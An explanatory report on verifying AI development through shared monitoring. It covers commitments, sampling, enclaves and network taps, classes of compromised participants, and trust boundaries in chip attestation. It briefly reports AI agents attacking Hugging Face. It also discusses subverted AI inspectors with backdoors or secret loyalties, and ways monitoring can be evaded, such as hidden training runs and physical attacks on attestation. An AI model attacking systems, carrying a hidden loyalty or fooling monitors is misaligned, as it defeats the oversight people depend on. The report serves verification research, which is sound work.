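# Compromised participants and trust boundaries in shared AI monitoring

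## How shared AI monitoring works and who takes part

In shared AI monitoring, several parties collect, check or rely on evidence about how AI companies and states develop and use AI. The participants in a monitoring scheme can be companies, auditors, governments or a mix of them. The simplest schemes have outside evaluators work inside an AI company. More ambitious designs would let one state check what another state's data centres are doing without seeing the models or data inside them. Every scheme assumes certain behaviour from its participants, and its value depends largely on what happens if one of them is deceived or coerced, or stops following the rules.

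### Who takes part

The Prover is the party being monitored, which must show that its AI activity follows the rules. It is usually a company that trains large models or a state with data centres in its territory. The Verifier demands the evidence and checks it. Under a treaty, the Verifier would be another state. Within one country, it could be a regulator or even a committee of the company's own board.

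An outside auditor checks the Prover on behalf of a Verifier or the public. METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that evaluate AI models, do this work today. Auditors need the Prover's cooperation to get access, so their independence is always partly in question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes what it looks for in an evaluator in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

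Equipment suppliers make the chips, the network devices and the secret keys inside them. The host government controls the data centre's site and can admit inspectors or turn them away. In its *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verifying international AI agreements by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares such visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaty. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. An inspector reads the logs, but an employee may know what the logs leave out, so MIRI also recommends whistleblower programmes and prearranged interviews with insiders.

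An AI system can also act as an inspector. It could read sensitive logs or test a model on the Prover's premises and report only its conclusion. This already happens inside AI companies. Casper and Mindermann (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including for safety evaluations, and that human operators may then struggle to verify that oversight.

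One organisation can hold several of these roles. Nvidia supplies many of the chips that participants in a scheme would have to trust, and is also among the companies that agreed in 2026 to submit to outside audits.

### The two-sided problem

Provers resist the most obvious check, a full inspection of everything they have, and some of their reasons are good. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. The machines that hold the weights also hold training data and customers' information. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Rival states worry more about inspection, since a monitoring device in a server hall could also be used for spying.

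The Verifier fears hidden violations. As MIRI discusses, a Prover might spread a forbidden training run over many small data centres, or submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. When a Prover refuses to show something, the Verifier also cannot tell from outside whether the refusal protects a trade secret or conceals a breach.

Designers limit monitoring to a few claims that the parties agree outsiders can check, while the weights, the data and everything unrelated stay hidden. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, describes this as structured transparency. One such claim is that certain chips only run finished models (inference) and do not train new ones. Another is that the model on those chips is the same one that passed certain tests. Checking declared chips gives no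 information about undeclared ones, so a scheme also needs a way to locate chips, through inspections or through chips that report their own location.

### The path of one piece of evidence

Take the claim that a hall of chips is doing inference only, and follow an hour of its activity through a typical design.

Monitoring first requires a record of the activity. Software on the machines logs each program that ran, with its inputs and outputs. The Prover writes this log, so the Verifier wants a second record that the Prover does not control. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a data cable without changing it, can supply one. Large-scale training needs very heavy traffic between chips, so even coarse measurements of bandwidth and power draw help distinguish it from inference.

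Next the Prover hands over a commitment, a short fingerprint of the log that will show later whether anyone changed it. The tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string (256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard). The same file always gives the same hash, a one-character change gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. A Verifier could still guess likely contents and hash the guesses, so the Prover mixes in a secret random number. For segment $x_i$ of the log and random number $r_i$, the hash is

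$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, x_i),$$

where $\|$ means that the two are joined end to end. The Prover then hashes these values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. Only the root goes to the Verifier. To open one segment out of a million later on, the Prover reveals that segment, its random number and about 20 other hashes (because $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$), and the Verifier checks that they lead to the same root.

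The Prover also digitally signs the root with a private key that it alone should hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. After that, the Prover cannot plausibly deny having sent this root. The commitment fixes what the Prover reported, but the report may have been incomplete from the start. The Verifier can use the tap to check for omissions by comparing the log with hashes of the traffic that actually crossed the cable.

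Once it has the root, the Verifier picks segments at random and challenges the Prover to open them. The order is essential, because a Prover that knew the sample in advance could keep just those segments clean. If a fraction $f$ of the segments contains forbidden work, and each of these would fail a check, then $k$ random checks catch at least one with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

With 300 checks, the Verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation that fills 1% of the log. If the violation fills only 0.1%, the chance drops to 26%, and the Verifier needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. Random sampling is therefore much better at catching long training runs than brief violations.

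In re-computation, a second machine tests an opened segment by running the recorded program on the recorded inputs and comparing its output with the recorded output. If the Prover spent the hour training a model but logged it as customer traffic, the logged inputs would not reproduce what the tap copied. The comparison needs some tolerance because chips can round numbers and order additions slightly differently. MIRI assumes that both sides trust the hardware used for re-computation, though other designs try to avoid this requirement.

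Re-computation needs the Prover's code and often its weights, so leaks are again a concern. One answer is a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a chip whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip produces an attestation, which identifies the running program by its hash and is signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The attestation lets the Prover confirm that the checking program is the agreed one and will release only a verdict, and it lets the Verifier confirm that the model under test matches the model in use. Both rely on the supplier, and MIRI cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

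Only a short list of verdicts leaves the building at the end, marking each segment as a match or mismatch. Verdicts on 300 segments carry at most 300 bits, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of billions of bytes, so the verdicts themselves cannot leak the weights.

### What exists in December 2026

The schemes that AI companies have actually set up look quite different. They work mainly by letting people in.

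The widest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) should have four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Under this structure, the Prover hires its own auditor, and the last Verifier is a committee of the Prover's board.

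The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the government's AI task force and the six companies set some, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

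The government has a separate arrangement, also voluntary, for reviewing frontier models itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the arrangement, so outsiders cannot judge what the reviews cover.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The case for this access is that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally,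 and that many depend as much on the procedures around the model as on the model itself. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the code-sharing platform Hugging Face. That problem arose during development, long before a final test would have taken place.

Anthropic has started its version of shared monitoring. On 15 October, it announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

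OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. The contract terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* address the two-sided problem. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

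Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, and the published terms support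 that reading.

No organization yet sets common standards for this kind of auditing, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model is FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that reporting, lists the intended tasks: supporting third-party tests before deployment, writing rules for reporting incidents, specifying how companies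 carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The planners had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or which companies would have to join.

Verification between the United States and China is at an even earlier stage. Amodei has outlined possible agreements of increasing difficulty, which ABC News summarised. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The speed limit would need evidence from inside data centres, and the hardware to supply it exists only as pilots. Amodo is building a re-computation system with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results,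 including failures.

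## What it means for a participant to be compromised

A compromised participant is one that no longer does what the scheme relies on it to do. This includes both a company that forges a log and an auditor who believes the forgery, though the two need very different treatment. To separate such cases, it helps to ask whether the party knows it is departing from the rules, whether it wants to, and whether it would stop if the outside influence on it ended.

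- A deceived participant follows the rules but acts on false evidence. It does not know that anything is wrong, does not want the result, and would act correctly if it saw the true record.
- A coerced participant knows that it is breaking the rules and would prefer not to. It gives in to pressure from someone else and would stop if the pressure did.
- A defecting participant knows what it is doing and wants to do it. It breaks or abandons the rules for its own ends, so it usually carries on even when nobody is influencing it.

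Accidents fall outside all three. A technician who misconfigures a logging tool may be acting on good evidence and under no pressure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes mistakes people make without realizing it, bad decisions they make deliberately without seeing the harm, and malicious acts. It has no class for coercion, in which one person acts and another has the harmful aim. AI monitoring needs such a class because governments can compel companies.

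Whether a participant is compromised always depends on the agreed rules. Anthropic may require METR to redact certain findings, so a permitted redaction in a METR report is no sign of compromise, even if the missing passage turns out to matter. Avižienis and colleagues would call that a specification fault, because the rules were wrong even though everyone followed them.

### Causes and behaviours

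Computer scientists usually classify failures by what the other participants can observe. In a crash, a participant stops and stays stopped. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* describes a more convenient version, the fail-stop failure, in which the others can tell that the participant has stopped.

An omission is a message that never arrives. *OmniBA*, by Kamp, Loss and colleagues, distinguishes participants whose outgoing messages may be lost from those whose incoming messages may be lost. Both kinds still follow the protocol honestly. An auditor whose reports the Prover blocks would belong to the first group, and an auditor who receives only part of the evidence would belong to the second.

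A Byzantine participant may do anything, including colluding with others or telling different participants different things. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) participant carries out every instruction correctly but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. For example, an inspector might report only true verdicts while using the evidence to estimate the size of a rival's models.

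*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) found that dividing participants into correct and faulty did not work for services that no central authority runs. One example was a backup service in which 500 students in a dormitory would store copies of each other's files. Each student would benefit from the service but would also have a reason to skimp on storage. The paper therefore uses three classes. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when it is against their interest, rational ones deviate if and only if they gain by it, and Byzantine ones may deviate for any reason.

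This division, known as BAR, takes only some motives into account. A rational participant weighs a threat like any other disadvantage, so a coerced company and a greedy one fall in the same class. A deceived auditor counts as altruistic or rational because it follows the protocol exactly. Colluders count as Byzantine even if each only wants a profit.

Deception, coercion and defection are causes, whereas crashes, omissions and the rest are behaviours. Any of these causes can produce any of the behaviours. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for machines, defining a fault as a cause and a failure as the event in which the service departs from what it should be.

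| Behaviour | Deceived | Coerced | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | An auditor switches off its monitor after a forged order | A supplier withdraws its engineers because its government demands it | A state expels the inspectors without notice |
| Omission | An inspector skips a hall that a false inventory lists as empty | An employee leaves a training run out of the log under threat of arrest | A company leaves the run out to get ahead of a rival |
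| Honest-but-curious | An inspector uses a tool that secretly copies what it reads | An inspector files true verdicts but has to share her notes with an intelligence service | A Verifier searches the evidence for trade secrets |
| Byzantine | An auditor sends out conflicting reports because it received conflicting logs | A supplier signs false attestations on government orders | A company gives its regulator and its auditor different logs |
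| Nearest BAR class | Altruistic or rational | Rational, with the threat as a cost | Rational if its gains are known, otherwise Byzantine |

Designers need to know how compromised participants can behave to decide what their checks must withstand. A rule for combining three auditors' verdicts has to handle a false verdict whatever the motive behind it. Cryptographers therefore say little about motives. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, Lindell and Pinkas (2009) define a corrupted party as one that follows the adversary's instructions, for whatever reason. Cryptographers do distinguish between models by when corruption happens. In the static model the same parties are corrupt from start to finish, while in the adaptive model an adversary can corrupt more of them along the way. The adaptive model fits monitoring better, since a government can start pressuring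 an honest auditor in the third year of an agreement.

Knowing why a participant is compromised helps designers choose a remedy and predict who else will fail. Better evidence helps a deceived auditor but not a coerced one. A majority vote of three auditors works well if they fail independently, but if all three read the same forged log, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Models of behaviour can miss the cause. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, by Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, surveys a tradition that began in 1967 with a model of machines testing one another. That model assumes that a working tester always judges correctly and only a faulty one gives unreliable results, so it doesn't allow for a deceived auditor, which is working but gives a false result.

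### Hard cases

Suppose a government orders a company to hide a training run. The company knows about the breach, so nobody has deceived it. It is coerced if it would report the run as soon as the order lapsed, but it has defected if it would keep hiding the run because the model is profitable. Outsiders will struggle to tell which is true, because the company has good reason to claim coercion either way. The classification also depends on who the participant is. If the state is the Prover under a treaty, the Prover has defected and the company is a coerced part of it.

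An auditor who suspects that a record is false but does not ask about it has partial knowledge of the problem. In this case, I would look at whether the rules require auditors to follow up on their doubts.

 

If the auditor has such a duty, it knowingly breaches it by staying silent. The auditor is then coerced if the Prover threatened to cut off its access, and defecting if it only wanted to keep a good client. If the auditor has no such duty, it still counts as deceived, and the rules need changing. The case is likely to come up, because under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that lacks the skill to become suspicious is a different problem, which Avižienis and colleagues class as incompetence. They expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether it amounts to malpractice.

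An employee bribed to delete log entries at an honest company would stop if the payments stopped, just as a threatened employee would stop if the threats did. But unlike the threatened employee, he wants the bargain, so he is defecting. His company is deceived and passes on the log in good faith, and the Verifier receives false evidence. If the managers discover the deletions and keep quiet, the company is defecting from then on. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A finding about a monitoring scheme should likewise specify the level it applies to.

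A state that leaves openly under an exit clause, with the required notice, is not compromised, because the scheme relied on it to give notice before leaving, not to stay forever. Engineers similarly distinguish a shutdown, in which someone with authority halts a service, from an outage caused by a failure. The remaining members still lose the state's evidence, much as they would after a fail-stop failure. Exits can end a scheme even if no one breaks a rule, since Aiyer and colleagues point out that rational participants refuse to take part when they would lose more than they gain. A state that starts a forbidden training run during its notice period has defected, because the rules still bind it.

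The three questions fit an AI inspector badly if someone has tampered with its training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged inspector might miss violations. A subverted one might have a backdoor, which leaves its behavior normal until it meets a particular trigger, or a secret loyalty, which needs no trigger. It is unclear whether such a model knows or wants anything in the relevant sense. It would stay compromised even if the outside influence ended after training, because the change remains in its weights.

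It is more practical to treat the inspector as a faulty component and the party that relies on its verdicts as deceived. A backdoor is dormant until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss it. Attestation only confirms that the approved model is running, so it does not reveal tampering that happened before the parties approved the model.

### Should a scheme assume the worst of everyone?

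Motives are hard to establish, so a designer might prefer to ignore them and prepare for the worst. The argument goes as follows:

1. A Verifier can see what participants do but not why they do it.
2. A scheme that expects cheats to behave in some limited way fails when they behave differently.
3. Byzantine behaviour includes every other kind, so a scheme that withstands it withstands them all.
4. The participants are so capable, and the possible harm so great, that the scheme cannot afford to misjudge them.
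5. Preparing for the worst costs less than that harm.
6. Therefore the scheme should treat every participant as Byzantine.

Schneider calls Byzantine failure the weakest assumption a designer can make about faults, and considers it prudent to design systems that tolerate such failures where lives are at stake. Aiyer and colleagues add that testing a protocol against a list of known attacks is not enough, because participants can invent others.

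Any one participant may be Byzantine, but a scheme can guarantee very little if all the others are too. According to Lindell and Pinkas, once an adversary controls half or more of the parties, no general protocol can guarantee that the honest parties get a result, or that the dishonest ones won't get theirs first and quit. A lone honest Verifier could still avoid accepting a false result, but it could not be sure of getting a true one.

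Protocols that tolerate Byzantine participants help honest members agree even when others lie, but they do not ensure that the evidence is true. They therefore offer no protection when honest auditors all rely on the same forged log.

Treating every fault as Byzantine also requires more copies of a service. Masking one Byzantine failure takes three copies, while masking one fail-stop failure takes two, and Schneider thinks that assuming fail-stop failures is enough for most applications. Treating all faults alike hurts honest participants too. Kamp and colleagues treat omissions separately so that parties who merely lose messages keep meaningful guarantees. An auditor would lose those guarantees under a scheme that classed it as a liar because the Prover had blocked its reports.

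Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, argue that full protection against malicious parties is "excessive and expensive to achieve" in many settings. They propose planning for a covert adversary instead, one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, takes the same approach. It makes the most pessimistic assumption about collusion, that each government may work with all of its companies. But it assumes that cheats want to stay hidden, because otherwise verification would have to make every secret computation physically impossible. According to the draft, political and commercial acceptance will probably depend on keeping the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

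Excessive requirements can make a project fail, and Avižienis and colleagues count them as faults. Their example is a planned US air traffic control system. Its original specification allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to 5 minutes. The failed development wasted $1.5 billion, although Avižienis and colleagues also blame the organisation's lack of competence.

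For AI monitoring, the most serious drawback of assuming that everyone at the Prover is hostile may be the loss of honest insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which depend mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. All three exploit the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. The published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors, and those for Gemini name 1,254. If a scheme treats all staff as hostile, its operators have no reason to listen to any of them. They would then depend on chip features and monitoring devices that, in the view of Baker and colleagues, cheats could probably get around until much more research is done. They would also lose the people best placed to explain why a company broke the rules, which the instruments cannot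 show.

This evidence is limited because a violator can confine the secret to a few carefully vetted and closely watched people. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of staff who need to know about it, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

A better rule is to require stronger evidence to clear a Prover than to suspect one. No employee's assurance should replace a technical check, since the employee may be deceived, coerced or bribed. But an employee's warning should be enough to trigger an extra check, which may find a violation that the scheme's instruments missed. If the warning is false, the scheme has wasted an inspection.

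## Where trust boundaries run and what must be trusted inside them

A technical check can clear a Prover only if the equipment used for the check works. The Verifier can examine some of that equipment but must trust the rest. The Prover is in the same position, because its secrets pass through the same machines. A party's trust boundary separates what it must assume behaves correctly from what it checks or treats as hostile.

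### How to find the boundary

The trust boundary for a claim contains everything whose failure could make the claim false without anyone noticing. The hardware and software inside that boundary form the trusted computing base.

Suppose a chip in the Prover's data centre attests that it ran an approved testing program, and the Verifier claims that this evidence is genuine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the sealed environments in AMD's server processors, says users must assume that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys secret and issues authentic certificates. They must also assume that AMD's firmware has no exploitable flaws and that the standard algorithms for encryption, hashing and signatures are secure. The Verifier must also trust the testing program, since attestation does not show that its code is correct. The Verifier does not have to trust the cloud company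 or its administrators. They can switch the machine off, but the Verifier will then notice that a report is missing.

The Prover's claim is that its secrets stay inside the trust boundary. To rely on this, it must trust the chip to keep its memory encrypted and the testing program to release only the verdict. It must also trust any inspector who can reach the machines. A design can satisfy one side and fail the other, so each side's claim needs its own list of what must be trusted.

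A component is trusted if a claim depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good reason to expect it to work. Schemes often depend on components that nobody has shown to be trustworthy. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for running AI on private data in the cloud, but excluded the AMD-based confidential-computing platform, which runs programs in sealed environments. The review is therefore not evidence that the platform is sound, though it may well be.

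How hard it is to establish trust in a component also depends on who relies on it. If only the Verifier does, the Verifier can build it at home from parts it chose. If both sides do, each must confirm that the other has not tampered with it, and nobody knows how to do that for complex electronics. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

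### Four places to put the checks

Designers can put the checks inside the AI chips, in devices on the network, in a separate evaluation facility, or in the hands of people. Each choice changes which people and components must be trusted.

| Placement | What the Verifier must trust | What the Prover must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The chip's maker, keys and firmware | The same, plus the program that does the checking | One flaw can affect every chip of that type |
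| Network devices | The devices, and the wiring that leads all traffic through them | The limits on what the devices send out | They see traffic, not computation |
| Evaluation facility | Its own computers there, and the match between submitted records and real activity | The seals on the room and the limits on output | The Prover's secrets sit there in readable form |
| People | The willingness of someone who knows of a violation to report it | The discretion of staff and inspectors | A small, loyal group can keep a secret |

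Chips have access to the most information about a computation. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip has direct access to the code it runs and the data it processes, while any outside device has to infer the computation from what it can measure. The drawback is that the Prover's own chips would have to help check the Prover.

The Verifier can choose who supplies a network device, and the device's engineers can put security ahead of speed. But to capture everything that passes between AI chips, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware right next to the chips, and small margins of error might require one device per chip. Devices placed further from the chips are easier to install but capture less traffic. Wherever a device is placed, the encrypted traffic it captures is useless unless the Prover later shares the keys.

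An evaluation facility is a small cluster for repeating computations and running tests. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of it so that each side can guard what it cares about. The Verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the Prover controls the room around them, including every cable and everyone who leaves. Arms-control researchers built something similar in CIVET, a fully inspectable system that analysed detector readings from nuclear warheads and gave inspectors only a go or no-go answer.

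Relying on people requires no new technology, and people also make the other placements harder to corrupt. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several sign-offs and becomes known to many people in the company. An order to plant a backdoor would therefore have witnesses.

### Why AI chips are hard to trust

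On-chip verification depends mainly on secure boot, which lets a chip run only system software that has been approved, usually by the chip's maker. Confidential computing adds a sealed environment and attestation. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current version of either feature could withstand an attack by a determined state.

Part of their case rests on the industry's security record. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no bug bounty programme when Baker and colleagues wrote. Its AI chips also lacked a hardware security module, a region that handles only security and is therefore simpler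 to protect.

Companies could change those habits, but other difficulties are inherent in the product. Security can slow a chip or delay its release, and buyers pay for speed. A Verifier in a rival state may distrust the designer and the factory, and the Prover controls the room where the chip runs. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some security records have improved. Hobbyists routinely defeated secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date.

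Since that paper appeared in July 2025, confidential computing has come to protect more of the machine, but it has also had a serious security failure. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a protected region that now extends from an Intel processor to Nvidia's GPUs and the links between them. Weights, prompts and generated text stay protected throughout, and each GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The user now has to trust both Intel and Nvidia.

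According to SecurityWeek, researchers with physical access to a server broke the current protections of both Intel and AMD in October 2025. This also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which depends on the processor's. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of such an attack below $1,000. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and AMD takes the same view.

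That exclusion is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who fears hackers and nosy administrators, because the cloud company guards the building. In AI monitoring, the Prover often owns the building, so the makers' guarantees leave out the party that the Verifier suspects.

As a partial remedy, AMD's firmware now checks the memory at start-up and includes the result in the attestation. An attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* addresses this by pairing the chip's report with a statement signed by the cloud provider, which shows that the machine is in the provider's data centre. This helps a customer who trusts the provider, but not a Verifier whose Prover *is* the provider. Newer proposals often still assume that the hardware is sound. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of large generative models, makes this assumption about the Intel and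 Nvidia hardware and excludes physical attacks.

Current chips can therefore protect a Prover's secrets from most outsiders. They can also supply good evidence if guards the Verifier trusts watch the machines. On their own, they are not enough for one state to trust a report from another state's data centre.

### Who had to be honest in Google's double-blind evaluations

The most advanced use of chip-based trust so far is between an AI developer and its evaluators. The evaluators want to hide their test questions, because the developer may train on them, even by accident. The developer wants to hide its model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026) that Google DeepMind had found a way to keep both hidden.

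The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, small enough to run on a single H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested it with prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The weights and prompts were loaded into an enclave, the kind of sealed environment described above, on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Under its procedure, each party uploads its secrets, both approve the code before it runs, and the enclave releases the results only to the agreed recipients. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

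According to the announcement, the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The results have value only if some other claims are also true.

| Claim | Who must be honest, or must have built a sound product |
|---|---|
| Google does not see the prompts | Intel, Nvidia and OpenMined; Google as cloud operator, author of the model's software, builder of the operating system and signer of the attestation; the evaluator's own staff |
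| The evaluator does not see the weights | Intel, Nvidia and OpenMined; Google's own staff |
| The answers came from the model that Google named | Intel, Nvidia and OpenMined; Google as supplier of the weights and signer of the attestation |
| The questions were new to the model | The owners of the prompts and whoever wrote them |
| The score reflects the answers | The evaluator, which graded them |

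Google appears in several roles in the first row, although it is the party that must not see the prompts. In principle, an enclave needs less trust than this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, argues that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. The report also describes how each side can keep trade secrets out of the code it shows the other. The hidden parts of the code may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

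The pilot fell short of this, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Rebuilding Gemini's software from open components would have taken too much engineering, so outsiders could not inspect all of the code that handled the prompts. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. The operating system's source code is open, but each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce a build to check that it matches the source. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. If Google had been determined to read the prompts, it probably could have done so without a chip maker's help. OpenMined is not a fully independent check either, because the report's lead author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined.

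Nothing suggests that Google cheated. The enclave is an improvement on a contract for a benchmark owner who mainly fears that prompts will slip into training data through a forgotten log. A Verifier who suspects Google itself would want stronger assurance. The parties could run the enclave at another cloud company and let the evaluator check Intel's and Nvidia's signatures directly, which would remove Google from most of its roles in the first row. But Google would then have to trust that company with its weights, which never left Google's own cloud in the pilot.

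For the third claim, attestation can tie the answers to the weights inside the enclave, but it can't show that customers get the same weights unless Google also attests the machines that serve customers. Better hardware would not remove this limit.

### A design with no jointly trusted processor

Rival states are unlikely to accept a scheme in which one side's companies make the chips and sign the attestations, and they can't easily make a chip that both trust. Ilhan and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to verify chips during design and manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey and proposes avoiding the problem by having each side bring its own processors while the other side watches everything those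 processors send.

The Secure Gateway Device sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world, usually just inside the point where internet encryption ends. It cleans the traffic, hashes it and passes the hashes to the Verifier.

When monitoring relies on splitting the fibre, the parts that both sides must trust are mostly optical splitters. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses strands of glass so that light entering one continues down two. A splitter has no logic that could misbehave, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope or swap it out and take it to a laboratory. Optical isolators let light through in only one direction, so a party that receives a copy cannot interfere with the original signal.

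The Verifier relies on the hash processor, which reads the Prover's traffic. The Prover worries that this processor will send out more than hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything the processor transmits. The Prover hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the result with that copy, so any extra data shows up as a mismatch.

Hashes of very short messages are still open to guessing, so Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much text each hash should cover. They assume that a fast hashing chip can try about $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ inputs in a month, and that a language model has about 1,000 plausible choices for each token (a word or piece of a word). The longest sequence that the chip could exhaust is then

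$$\log_{1000}\left(5.2 \times 10^{20}\right) \approx 7 \text{ tokens},$$

so they recommend at least 10 tokens per message. Hashing 100 network packets together would also solve the problem.

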